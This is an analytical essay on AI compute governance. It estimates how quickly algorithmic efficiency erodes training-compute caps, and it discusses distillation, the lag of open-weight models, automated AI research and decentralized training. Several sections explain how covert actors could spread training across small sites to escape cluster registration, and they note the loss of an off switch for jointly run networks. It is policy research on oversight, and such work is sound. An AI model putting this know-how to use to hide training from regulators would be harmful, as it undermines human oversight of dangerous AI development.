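A lead does not help if every model above a fixed level of capability is dangerous in itself, for instance because nobody can control it. A stronger model is no defence, since it is at least as hard to control. The largest developers reach the dangerous level first, but even if they recognise it and hold back, rising efficiency still lets others reach it. Pilz and colleagues conclude that overseeing large computing clusters may be inadequate in this case and that governments might need moratoria on particular lines of research.

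A compute restriction also changes the order in which developers reach a capability X. Their basic model holds each actor's spending constant, but in practice the largest developers have increased their spending faster than others, and a cap stops them from extending their lead this way. If regulators keep lowering the cap to hold law-abiding developers below X, the covert project that eventually reaches X will be the first to do so, and nobody will have studied a model with X in order to prepare.

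### The life of a limit

Let R be the compute that a dangerous system requires today, U the compute that an actor can use without the authorities noticing, and g the yearly gain in efficiency. After t years the requirement has fallen to R/g^t. The limit stops working against that actor when the requirement reaches U. Setting R/g^t equal to U and solving for t gives

t = ln(R/U) / ln(g).

Take an actor with 16 H100s, which together would fill only two ordinary servers. Running for a year at 35% of peak speed, they perform

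16 × 10^15 FLOP per second × 0.35 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP.

Suppose the dangerous system requires 10^27 FLOP, roughly the size of the largest training runs of 2026 and about 5,700 times what the actor has. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, the limit lasts about eight years (ln 5,700 / ln 3 ≈ 8.6 / 1.1). If efficiency instead rose by 12% a year, a tenth of that logarithmic rate, the limit would last ten times as long, almost 80 years.

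The table applies the formula to the estimates above, for this actor and for one with 1,000 H100s.

| Yearly gain | Basis | Life against 16 H100s (years) | Life against 1,000 H100s (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.12 | A tenth of the threefold rate | 79 | 41 |
| 1.57 | Dwarkesh Podcast, small controlled runs | 19 | 10 |
| 2.1 | Gundlach and colleagues | 12 | 6 |
| 3 | The 2024 estimate | 7.9 | 4.1 |
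| 6 | Ho and colleagues | 4.8 | 2.5 |
| 10 | Epoch AI, best guess | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| 20 | MIRI, forecast | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| 60 | MIRI, highest estimate | 2.1 | 1.1 |

Because R and U enter only through a logarithm, errors in them matter less than one might expect. If an actor has about 60 times as many chips, the limit lasts roughly half as long. If the dangerous system needs ten times more compute than regulators thought, the limit lasts about two years longer, assuming efficiency triples each year. The uncertainty about g is more serious, since the published estimates alone imply that the same limit could last anywhere from two to nineteen years.

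Cheaper hardware shortens these times. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) finds that AI chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023. If the hidden actor has a fixed budget and keeps buying the latest chips, U also grows by 49% a year, and the formula becomes t = ln(R/U) / (ln g + ln 1.49). Eight years becomes just under six. The reduction is larger when algorithms improve slowly, from 79 years to 17. Slowing algorithmic progress therefore adds much less time unless the authorities also keep new chips away from covert projects.

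Regulators can respond by lowering the cap. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a cap of 10^25 FLOP would have to fall to about 4 × 10^23 after three years to keep the same capability out of reach. It would then apply to many more developers, and inspectors would have to monitor smaller clusters. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) likewise concludes that monitoring under a treaty has to cover more hardware over time or a large amount from the start.

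The formula is only a rough guide. It counts only the final training run, not the experiments behind it, so a project that had to develop its own methods would need longer. It also assumes that the hidden actor learns of every improvement as soon as anyone makes it, and that g stays constant. But a cap might slow the research that raises efficiency, and a sudden change of method could make the limit ineffective at once.

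### Copying, post-training and longer thinking

A technique that cuts the compute requirement by a factor of m all at once shortens the life of a limit by ln(m)/ln(g) years, where g is the factor by which efficiency improves each year. If efficiency triples each year, a tenfold saving takes about two years off. The threefold figure for pre-training doesn't include these one-time savings, but the higher estimates of g include some of them, so adding those separately would count them twice.

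Distillation means training a weaker model on a stronger model's outputs. An early example, DistilBERT, was a compressed version of a Google language model that kept 97% of the original's capabilities with 3% of the training compute, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives results for models from Alibaba's Qwen family after further training on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger Chinese reasoning model. On a set of competition mathematics problems, R1 scored 79.8%, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%.

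In his analysis, Ho concludes that distillation probably reduces the compute needed several-fold across a broad range of tasks, and sometimes far more on a narrow one. He doubts it can make up for having ten times less compute. Distilled models also tend to do worse outside the tests their developers had in mind.

Distillation needs a stronger model to copy, so it can help a covert project reach the level of existing systems but can't supply the capabilities of a system that nobody has built. Covert developers therefore can't use this shortcut to a dangerous system if a compute restriction begins before anyone builds one. If the restriction begins afterwards, it also has to keep them from getting the system's outputs.

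Post-training does not require a stronger model. The largest recent gain came from reasoning models, which learn by trial and error to work through a problem at length before answering. According to Epoch AI, the first reasoning models improved as much on some benchmarks as they would have with ten times the training compute. According to its *AI software progress*, this made them as big an improvement as the Transformer, at least on those tests.

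Reasoning moves some of the compute a model needs from training to use. A model that thinks for longer gives better answers but uses more compute for each one. Limits on training runs don't count this inference-time compute, so a developer can stay below a cap and get more capability later by letting the model think for longer. A small covert project benefits less than a large company because it has few chips to run the finished model on. It might be able to solve one hard problem slowly but not run thousands of copies at once.

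### The lag of open-weight models

The cheapest way to get a capability is to download a model that already has it. An open-weight model is one whose parameters the developer has published, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it or train it further. Once a model is published this way, the compute needed to train it no longer limits who can get its capabilities. The delay between the best closed models and open ones that match them therefore directly measures how long existing capabilities stay with a few companies.

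Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by four months on average since January, up from its figure of about three months in October 2025. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports the latest measurement, made on 3 December, in which the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

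The true lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models?*, a forum analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimates that open models trail by more than half a year in hacking skills. The gap also widens and narrows in cycles, according to SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up*. A leading lab finds a new approach and jumps ahead, then the others work out how it did so and catch up.

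Open-weight developers have stayed close to the frontier with much less compute. In Epoch AI's data, Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored slightly higher on a broad capability index than Grok 4 had six months earlier, with about 1/86 of the training compute. GPT-5 is a fairer comparison, because Grok 4 was weak for the compute it used. Kimi K2.5 scored within two points of GPT-5 with about an eleventh of the estimated compute. Its training run used 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is also below the European Union's threshold of 10^25.

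These developers are companies with large clusters, so a lag of a few months does not mean that someone with 16 chips could have trained the same models. But such a person can often run them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year. It also describes an October 2026 experiment in which GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight model at hacking, used public security fixes that had not yet reached Firefox users to produce working attacks on six releases of the browser, for about $1,000 each. A cap on future training runs does not affect models that people have already downloaded, and in this case the defence is to deliver the fixes faster.

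## Whether limits on compute also slow the research that reduces the need for it

The calculations above assume that algorithms keep improving at the same rate after a restriction begins. But researchers need compute to test new algorithms. If a restriction also left too little compute for their experiments, the amount a dangerous system requires would fall more slowly, and the restriction would stay effective for longer. How much longer depends on how much compute the research takes and on whether more or better researchers can make up for a shortage of it.

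### The compute behind 36 innovations

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated how much compute researchers used to develop 36 improvements to pre-training. Barnett, who works at MIRI, chose improvements used in Meta's Llama 3 or in DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, including those inherited from earlier versions. Both companies had described their training in detail.

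For each innovation, Barnett estimated the total compute used to train all the models in the paper that introduced it. He also recorded the combined speed of the hardware. The experiments behind the Transformer, for example, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight chips, whose combined speed was less than a tenth of a single H100's.

| Compute used in the original experiments | Number of innovations |
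|---|---|
| Negligible | 9 |
| Up to 10^21 FLOP | 9 |
| 10^21 to 10^22 FLOP | 6 |
| 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP | 5 |
| More than 10^23 FLOP | 7 |

Most of the nine in the top row are faster ways of doing the same calculation. Researchers can check them without training a model, but they may need many chips at once. One method of splitting a model across chips ran on the equivalent of about 480 H100s.

Barnett then asked how many of the innovations a cap on compute would have blocked. A cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would have blocked only about half, as would a cap of eight H100s per developer. He concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival countries.

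These caps are far stricter than any limit on the size of a training run. They would restrict either the total computation a developer does in a given period, perhaps to 10^21 FLOP a month, or the total hardware it owns. The most compute-intensive of the 36, a 2024 method that trains a model to predict several words ahead, took 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP, so a rule that only forbade runs above 10^25 FLOP would not have blocked any of them.

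Research has come to use more compute, however. Among innovations that used a significant amount of compute, the amount grew 2.5-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4), and the speed of the hardware grew 2.1-fold a year. Both rose faster than falling prices can explain. If these trends continue, the median innovation of 2028 will use about 10^24 FLOP and 1,000 H100s. Barnett thinks caps at those levels might slow progress.

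Barnett's table suggests that strict caps would already have more effect than the overall figure of one half implies. A cap of 10^21 FLOP would have blocked all eight innovations from 2024, four of which took more than 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP. The result for eight H100s also leaves out 13 innovations whose hardware he could not determine, and ten of those took more than 10^22 FLOP.

On the other hand, researchers did not necessarily need all the compute they used. People with plenty of chips have little reason to use them sparingly, and a group with fewer chips can run its experiments for longer. The 16 H100s in the earlier example, running for a year, could just about have performed the experiments for any one of the 36 except the one that used the most compute. All 36 together add up to about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, a fourteenth of GPT-4's training run, which would take those 16 chips more than eight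 years. The true total was higher, because papers rarely report failed experiments. Barnett also leaves out post-training and anything the closed labs have invented but not published.

### Testing ideas at scale

Papers that introduce an idea often don't show that it works in a large model. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) cites industry researchers who report that many ideas do well in small experiments and then scale poorly. Gundlach and colleagues found that some of the most important inventions save more compute in larger runs. Scher considers a cluster of eight H100s effectively undetectable. A hidden group with such a cluster could therefore produce plenty of promising ideas, but to learn which ones are worth using in a large model, it would need more hardware, which is easier to detect.

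An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* shows how much could depend on this. The usual assumption is that capability depends on A × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute, so better algorithms help equally at any scale. The appendix contrasts this with an extreme alternative,

capability = min(A, T) × T,

in which better algorithms stop helping once A reaches T. Capability can then never exceed T², however good the research. If the world worked like this, a cap on training compute would also put a ceiling on capability.

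But researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they were working on ever larger models. The appendix suggests that if compute stayed scarce, they would look for methods that make better use of small runs, as academic groups already do to some extent. Barnett expects the same. A cap might therefore slow algorithmic research overall but push the remaining research towards the methods most useful to a covert project.

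### Can researchers make up for missing compute?

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, researchers and compute are substitutes, and a lab short of chips can compensate by designing and choosing its experiments more carefully. If σ is below 1, they are complements, so extra researchers help less and less, and the available compute limits how much research the lab can do however many people it hires.

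Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded as compute became much cheaper relative to wages between 2014 and 2024. The estimate was 2.58, meaning that a 1% fall in the price of compute relative to wages led labs to use about 2.58% more compute per employee. Any value above 1 means the two inputs are substitutes, so this estimate makes them strong substitutes.

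A second version of the model gave the opposite answer. It assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest current models, and so counts the input as

number of experiments = research compute / training compute of a leading model.

Leading models have grown so fast that the price of one such experiment has risen faster than wages. On this measure, the estimate of σ was −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

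Both estimates are weak evidence. Whitfill and Wu had 27 observations, counted all employees because they had no separate figures for researchers, and assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI used much more compute for experiments than for final training runs. Calculating compute prices differently lowers the first estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, which would make compute and research labor mild complements rather than substitutes. The second estimate stays near or below zero in all their checks, but it assumes that useful experiments have to be large, which is the point in dispute.

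Even if that assumption is right, it may not be a reason for a cap. Suppose a government cuts the largest permitted run to a tenth of its former size and leaves companies' hardware alone. Companies can then run ten times as many experiments at the full permitted size, so research into methods that work below the cap may speed up. A cap slows the relevant research only if experiments have to be close in size to the dangerous system itself, and not just to the largest legal model.

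### Growth in compute and growth in capability

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) assume that compute is the bottleneck and forecast how slower compute growth would affect AI capability. They measure capability by time horizon, the length of software task that an AI system completes with 50% reliability, based on how long the task takes a human. The evaluation organisation METR found that time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. OpenAI's compute also grew at a steady rate.

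In their model, capability depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, A. Efficiency improves according to

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ,

where E is the compute spent on experiments, λ is how much extra experiments help, and β is how quickly ideas get harder to find. At β = 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate that the same experiments can sustain. When E grows steadily, efficiency settles into growing at λ/β times the rate of E. If training and experimental compute grow together, capability growth is then proportional to compute growth, and halving one halves the other.

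OpenAI's spending forecasts show compute growth slowing after about 2028. One projection based on those forecasts has AI reaching a time horizon of one month in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the simple trend suggests. If the time horizon is measured on tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the delay is seven years.

As a check, they compared models of different sizes within Meta's Llama 3.1 family and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family. Time horizon rose with compute at a similar rate in both, roughly as the theory predicts, though it levelled off somewhat for the largest models. They call this evidence limited. It also doesn't test the more important assumption, that researchers contribute nothing to the pace of algorithmic progress beyond the compute they use. Adding human researchers to the model changes the result only slightly, with halved compute growth cutting capability growth by about 45%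 instead of 50%, but adding AI researchers could change it a lot.

The same equation shows what would happen if experimental compute stopped growing altogether. Efficiency would keep improving, but more slowly each year. Starting from the threefold yearly gain used earlier, after t years it would have multiplied by

(1 + 1.1 × β × t)^(1/β).

The actor with 16 H100s needs a 5,700-fold improvement in efficiency, which would take about eight years if efficiency keeps tripling every year. With β at 0.5 and experimental compute frozen, the same gain would take about 136 years. A cap that froze experimental compute would therefore stay effective for longer, because each improvement makes the next one harder and nobody could compensate by running more experiments.

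### When AI does the research

AI systems that do research weaken this result, because a covert project using them would need fewer skilled people, who are scarce and might reveal it. Scher points out that these systems are easy to copy and harder to detect than human researchers. They need compute to run, so a project with few chips has to divide them between running the systems and running their experiments. A large company does not face this tradeoff under a cap that applies only to training runs.

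Better algorithms also let the same chips run more AI researchers, who can then find still better algorithms. Whitfill and Wu work out when this loop would produce explosive growth on a fixed stock of hardware. If σ is below 1, growth explodes only when ideas become easier to find as the field advances, which they consider fairly implausible. If σ is exactly 1, growth explodes when labour's share of research input times λ/β exceeds 1. Whitfill and colleagues quote estimates for OpenAI of 0.67 for the share and 0.95 for λ/β. The product is about 0.64, so progress would still slow, but much less than it would without AI researchers.

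The table applies these figures to the actor with 16 H100s. Both columns start from a threefold yearly gain and hold all compute constant. The values of β are illustrative, since the estimates give only the ratio of β to λ.

| β | Life of the limit if only experiments drive research (years) | Life if AI researchers also multiply (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 28 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 136 | 19 |
| 1 | 5,200 | 56 |

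AI researchers remove most of the extra time, but the limit still lasts longer than the original eight years. The times in the second column would be shorter if AI sped up research sharply at the start, and longer if σ were below 1.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses current data to test for a runaway loop. It finds that progress would accelerate without extra inputs if each additional point on Epoch AI's capability index raised research productivity by at least 15%. Anthropic's engineers reported in early 2026 that AI made them four times as productive. Spread over the 16 points Anthropic's models had gained since February 2025, that is a 9% gain per point. The fourfold figure is probably too high, but the gain per point also seems to be rising.

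The paper also describes an experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found the first improvements cheaply but roughly stopped making progress after a few thousand dollars per run, while human contributors kept finding more. If AI agents keep running out of ideas this quickly, a cap would last longer than the right-hand column implies. OpenAI evidently finds such agents worth running, since it reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

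### How much AI already speeds up research

The most detailed evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff had access to internal data for eleven weeks and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the speedup were near 1.3 times or 3 times.

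*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

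Even if the figure of two is right, compute seems to hold research back. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates how much faster researchers must be working. Because capability also depends on training compute, doubling the growth of capability requires algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, research labour must rise by the square of that, or four- to ninefold. Allowing for ideas getting harder to find, Cotra suggests the rise is about tenfold. On these assumptions, a tenfold increase in labour has produced only a two- to threefold increase in algorithmic progress.

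Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that compute matters more than METR thinks. When a company's researchers become much faster, it has a strong incentive to buy more compute for their experiments. Taking this into account, Tadepalli attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI and concludes that the case for restricting research compute is stronger. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule this out, because experiments are a separate use of chips.

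Evidence from the wider field points to a smaller effect. METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes models from other developers. According to Bot Mutiny, METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. IFP, a Washington think tank, reports that Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026, although Anthropic's own tests placed its Mythos models on a new, higher trend line.

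### When a cap would reinforce itself

A cap on compute would also slow the research that reduces the need for it if small experiments turned out to be a poor guide to large models, and if automated AI researchers could not get around this by predicting the results. The cap would also have to cover the hardware used for experiments and for running those automated researchers. If small experiments are a good guide, or automated researchers can learn much more from each one, the compute requirement keeps falling and the cap becomes less effective. A cap on run size alone probably becomes less effective in most cases, because companies could still use all their other chips to find methods that work below it. To address this, Barnett proposes combining caps with legal limits on the research itself.

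To reduce the uncertainty, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* proposes giving teams inside AI companies randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute, which would directly measure how well one replaces the other. That would be expensive, so it also suggests using AI labour in place of human labour, or asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. The companies would have to cooperate. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic has proposed publishing how much of its research AI performs and how it allocates its compute.

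## Decentralized training across many small sites

Better algorithms weaken a compute limit by lowering the compute that a dangerous system requires. Decentralized training could also weaken the limit, by letting an actor use more compute without the authorities noticing. The method involves training one model on machines in many places, joined by slow connections such as the public internet. Inspectors can find a large training run because it normally needs a large data centre. The run would be harder to find if a developer could get the same result from hundreds of small sites.

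### Why training needs fast links

At each training step, the machines process a batch of text and calculate a gradient, a list of small changes to the parameters that would improve the model's predictions. The simplest way to share the work is data parallelism, in which every machine holds a full copy of the model and processes part of the batch. The machines must then average their gradients before the next step to keep their copies identical. A gradient contains one number for each parameter, so it is as large as the model.

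Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works out how long this would take over home internet connections, which typically upload about 60 million bits per second (60 Mbps). The example is DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. Each number takes 32 bits, and every machine has to both send and receive, so one synchronization takes

2 × 671 billion × 32 bits / 60 million bits per second ≈ 8 days.

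DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). In batches of 63 million tokens, that is about 235,000 steps, which would take about 5,000 years at eight days each. According to the MIRI report *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), the standard connection in a modern data centre carries 400 billion bits per second or more, which is thousands of times faster.

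### How developers cut the communication

The biggest saving comes from synchronizing less often. In DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps without contacting the others, then sends the change in its parameters over those steps. The sites average these changes, treat the average as one large update, and all continue from the result. The 2023 paper that introduced DiLoCo found that sites could go 500 steps between synchronizations with only a small loss of quality. In the DeepSeek example, that would cut communication time from 5,000 years to ten years.

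DiLoCo becomes less efficient as the number of sites grows, because copies of the model that train separately diverge, and their average may be worse than any of them. Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight is equivalent to dividing the training compute by 1.5. If each further eightfold increase has the same effect, 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute as a single data centre to produce an equally good model. Rahman built a simulator from published experiments and likewise found that the number of copies usually accounts for most of the lost efficiency. In the simulated runs, this effect alone wasted between 10% and 85% of the compute, while the longer gaps between synchronizations wasted only 2% to 10%. Large models lose less efficiency than small ones. *SPICE* (2026) introduces a method in which each machine sends fewer numbers to more of the others, which limits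 the loss of quality as the number of copies grows.

Sites can also send less at each synchronization, either by rounding each number to fewer bits or by sending only the largest changes and saving the rest for a later update. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) did both in *Covenant-72B*. Their machines sent 64 of every 4,096 numbers and used 14 bits for each, 2 for the value and 12 for its position. Sending fewer numbers cuts the data by a factor of 64, and shortening each from 32 bits to 14 brings the total reduction to a factor of about 146. Rahman estimates that this compression wastes only about 1% of the compute. Covenant-72B's machines also trained for 30 steps between synchronizations. With the same settings, the communication in the DeepSeek example would take a little over a year. A later version of DiLoCo avoids much of the remaining delay by sending one part of the model at a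 time while training continues.

With all these methods, each site needs enough memory for a complete copy of the model. Developers can avoid this by splitting the model, so that each machine holds a few layers and passes its results to the next machine. This works better for larger models, because doubling a model's width doubles the data that machines pass on but quadruples the calculation, so communication takes up a smaller share of the time. The startup Pluralis Research compresses the intermediate results up to 100-fold, but errors from compression build up along the chain. On Rahman's cautious assumptions, splitting a model into eight parts wastes 44% of the compute.

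Reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind reasoning models, is easier to spread across sites because much of the work is generating attempts at problems, which machines can do separately. In the asynchronous version, these machines use a copy of the model that is typically two to five updates old, so they can keep working while the latest one is being sent. This requires extra computation, because the machines that update the model have to process every attempt again with the current parameters.

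The startup Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines to train INTELLECT-2 in this way, starting from an existing model with 32 billion parameters. The machines generating attempts used four times as much compute as those updating the model. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, point to benchmark results in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from, though they are unsure whether decentralization was the cause.

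### How large the runs have become

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralized pre-training runs had used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about 1,000 times less than the largest runs overall, such as Grok 4's. The compute used in decentralized runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for leading models. If both trends continued, decentralized training would catch up in five and a half years.

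Epoch AI doubts that decentralized training will catch up with centralized training this decade. It thinks the bandwidth problem can be solved and that collecting enough chips will be harder. To see how large a network might become, it looked at two existing ones. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, peaked at 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP per second. At that rate, 100 days of computing would total about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly the amount used to train GPT-4. The Bitcoin network has about $30 billion of equipment, and the same money spent on AI hardware could support a training run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

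From these comparisons, Epoch AI concludes that the largest decentralized networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold, and that training runs on them could grow 50- to 5,000-fold if they also lasted longer. It expects the fast growth to continue for three to six years. But if runs grew 20-fold a year, even a 5,000-fold increase would take less than three years, and frontier runs would still be about 20 times larger.

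The comparisons also favour decentralized training. Kryś and colleagues caution that AI training is a very different workload from Folding@home's, so Folding@home's speed doesn't directly indicate how fast a similar network could train AI. Bitcoin's specialised machines can't train AI models, so the Bitcoin figure only indicates how much hardware people will buy when a network pays them.

The table compares four runs. The compute figures for Pluralis-8B and for Consilience, a model from the startup Nous Research, use the standard approximation of six FLOP per parameter per token.

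| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | Approved sites, up to 14 |
| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | Approved sites |
| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | Open to anyone, up to 20 sites at a time |
| Pluralis-8B (July 2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | Open to anyone, 330 machines in all |

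The decentralized runs of 2026 fall well short of the earlier trend. Another year of 20-fold growth would have produced a run of about 10^25 FLOP, but Covenant-72B, the largest run of its kind when it came out, lies within the range that Epoch AI had already reported. If the largest models of 2026 used about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, as the forum estimate cited earlier suggests, they used some 2,700 times as much compute as Covenant-72B, and the gap between them and decentralized runs has widened.

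The engineering of decentralized training has improved more than its scale. Covenant-72B's machines trained for 20 minutes at a time and then communicated for 70 seconds, so they spent about 94.5% of the time training. For INTELLECT-1, which is a seventh of the size, the figure was 82%.

Lidin and colleagues found that Covenant-72B performed about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a data centre in 2023. Covenant-72B scored 67.1% against 65.6% on a broad test of knowledge, and 80.6% against 84.3% on a test of common sense. It used a little over half as much compute, but decentralization may still have reduced its performance. Training data had improved since Llama 2, and training on the same data in a data centre might have produced a better model.

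*Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters across three supercomputers up to 7,400 km apart and compared it with a version trained centrally. The distributed version had a perplexity of 34.7 and the central one 28.2. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.) The paper calls its method "operational rather than competitive". The gap would probably have been smaller with a larger model.

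### Companies that link their own data centres

Decentralized training can mean three different things: a company linking its own large data centres, volunteers openly pooling their machines, or a covert project spreading its chips over small sites. Policy debates often treat these as the same, although each threatens a different part of a compute restriction. Kryś and colleagues suggest using "distributed" for training in which one organisation coordinates the sites, and "decentralised" for training in which a community supplies the hardware and nobody is in charge.

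Companies link data centres mainly because they can't get enough electricity in one place. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a network of 23 sites near existing American gas plants, joined by 4,800 km of dedicated optical fibre and drawing 10 gigawatts in total. The sites could complete a training run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP, a hundred times the compute used to train Grok 4, in about 100 days. The links would be fast enough for the sites to synchronize at every training step, which would add at most five days. Connecting the sites would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres. NVIDIA has already trained a model with 340 billion parameters across two data centres about 1,000 km apart.

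Google DeepMind's Decoupled DiLoCo, from April 2026, reduces the need for dedicated fibre. In earlier versions, one slow or broken site could hold up all the others. Each site now trains at its own pace. A central program waits until a minimum number of sites have sent updates, combines them, and continues without the rest. Updates from sites that have processed more text are given more weight, and a site that drops out can catch up later.

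*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports training a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, over connections of 2 to 5 billion bits per second. Training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronization. In a separate comparison, models trained with the paper's method averaged 64.1% on benchmarks, compared with 64.4% for conventionally trained models. In simulations with eight data centres, the method cut the required bandwidth from 198 to 0.84 billion bits per second.

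It also handles hardware failures much better. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) simulated 2.4 million chips that each failed about once a year. Sixteen decoupled groups of chips spent 86% of their time on useful work, compared with 40% for a single synchronized system that could drop its failed parts. The team's real experiments used only thousands of chips. Their connections were at least 30 times faster than the home internet in the DeepSeek example, so the results apply more to data centres than to home computers.

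Linking data centres mainly weakens rules about individual sites. A limit on the size of one data centre does little if a company can join twenty of them. The proposal to limit the speed of connections between chips, which Sastry and colleagues discussed, has the same weakness. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes a warning that such restrictions are "increasingly questionable" because large-scale training can now work with a hundredth of the bandwidth. Electricity shortages also limit training less.

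A threshold set in total FLOP still works if it counts the compute at every site. Governments would also still know which companies to watch. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz say that only about a dozen companies own data centres able to supply a leading training run, even across several locations. Governments can track those companies' chip purchases and would notice long fibre links being built. This kind of decentralization therefore lets known companies train larger models but adds little unmonitored compute.

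### Open volunteer networks

An open network isn't hidden either, since it has to recruit in public. At least 70 participants contributed to Covenant-72B, joining and leaving as they liked. They were volunteers only in a loose sense, because each needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips and the network rewarded them for useful work. Pluralis-8B was closer to the usual idea of volunteer computing. According to *Agora* (2026), Pluralis Research's paper on the project, most of its machines used consumer graphics cards and ordinary internet connections, and the run took 40 days. Each participant held only one part of the model, so nobody ever had all of it.

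Regulators may have nobody to hold responsible for a decentralized training run. The EU's rules, for example, place their duties on a model's provider, but a network that its participants run jointly may have no provider and nobody who can carry out an order to stop. Kryś and colleagues warn about this loss of an off switch, which would matter during training, and afterwards if the same machines ran the finished model.

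Researchers found that no training network was fully decentralised in 2025, and the run that trained Covenant-72B wasn't either. A validator program scored the participants' updates and chose which to include, and the machines exchanged those updates through a commercial cloud storage service. A government that wanted to stop such a run could start with the company that organised it or the one that stored its data.

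These networks are also small. Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A network as powerful as Folding@home could exceed that threshold, but exceeding the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP would take a network on Bitcoin's scale. Governments may also be reluctant to ban these networks outright. Kryś and colleagues note that collectively owned models could keep power from concentrating in a few companies, and that people might let a decentralized system learn from private data they would not give to an AI company.

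### Secret networks and MIRI's definition of a cluster

A covert project could divide its chips among many sites, each too small to require registration. This could keep the authorities from learning where the hardware is, which is the purpose of registration.

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes how MIRI dealt with this problem in its proposed international agreement to halt dangerous AI development. The original text would have required governments to register and monitor every "covered chip cluster" with more computing capacity than 16 H100s. Chips counted as one cluster if they were in the same place, were joined by links faster than 25 gigabits per second, or worked together over any network. MIRI chose that speed because it is slower than the links between AI chips in data centres but faster than almost any internet connection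 elsewhere.

The last part of that definition already covered decentralized training, but inspectors would have had trouble enforcing it. If they found one small site, its owner could deny that it belonged to anything larger.

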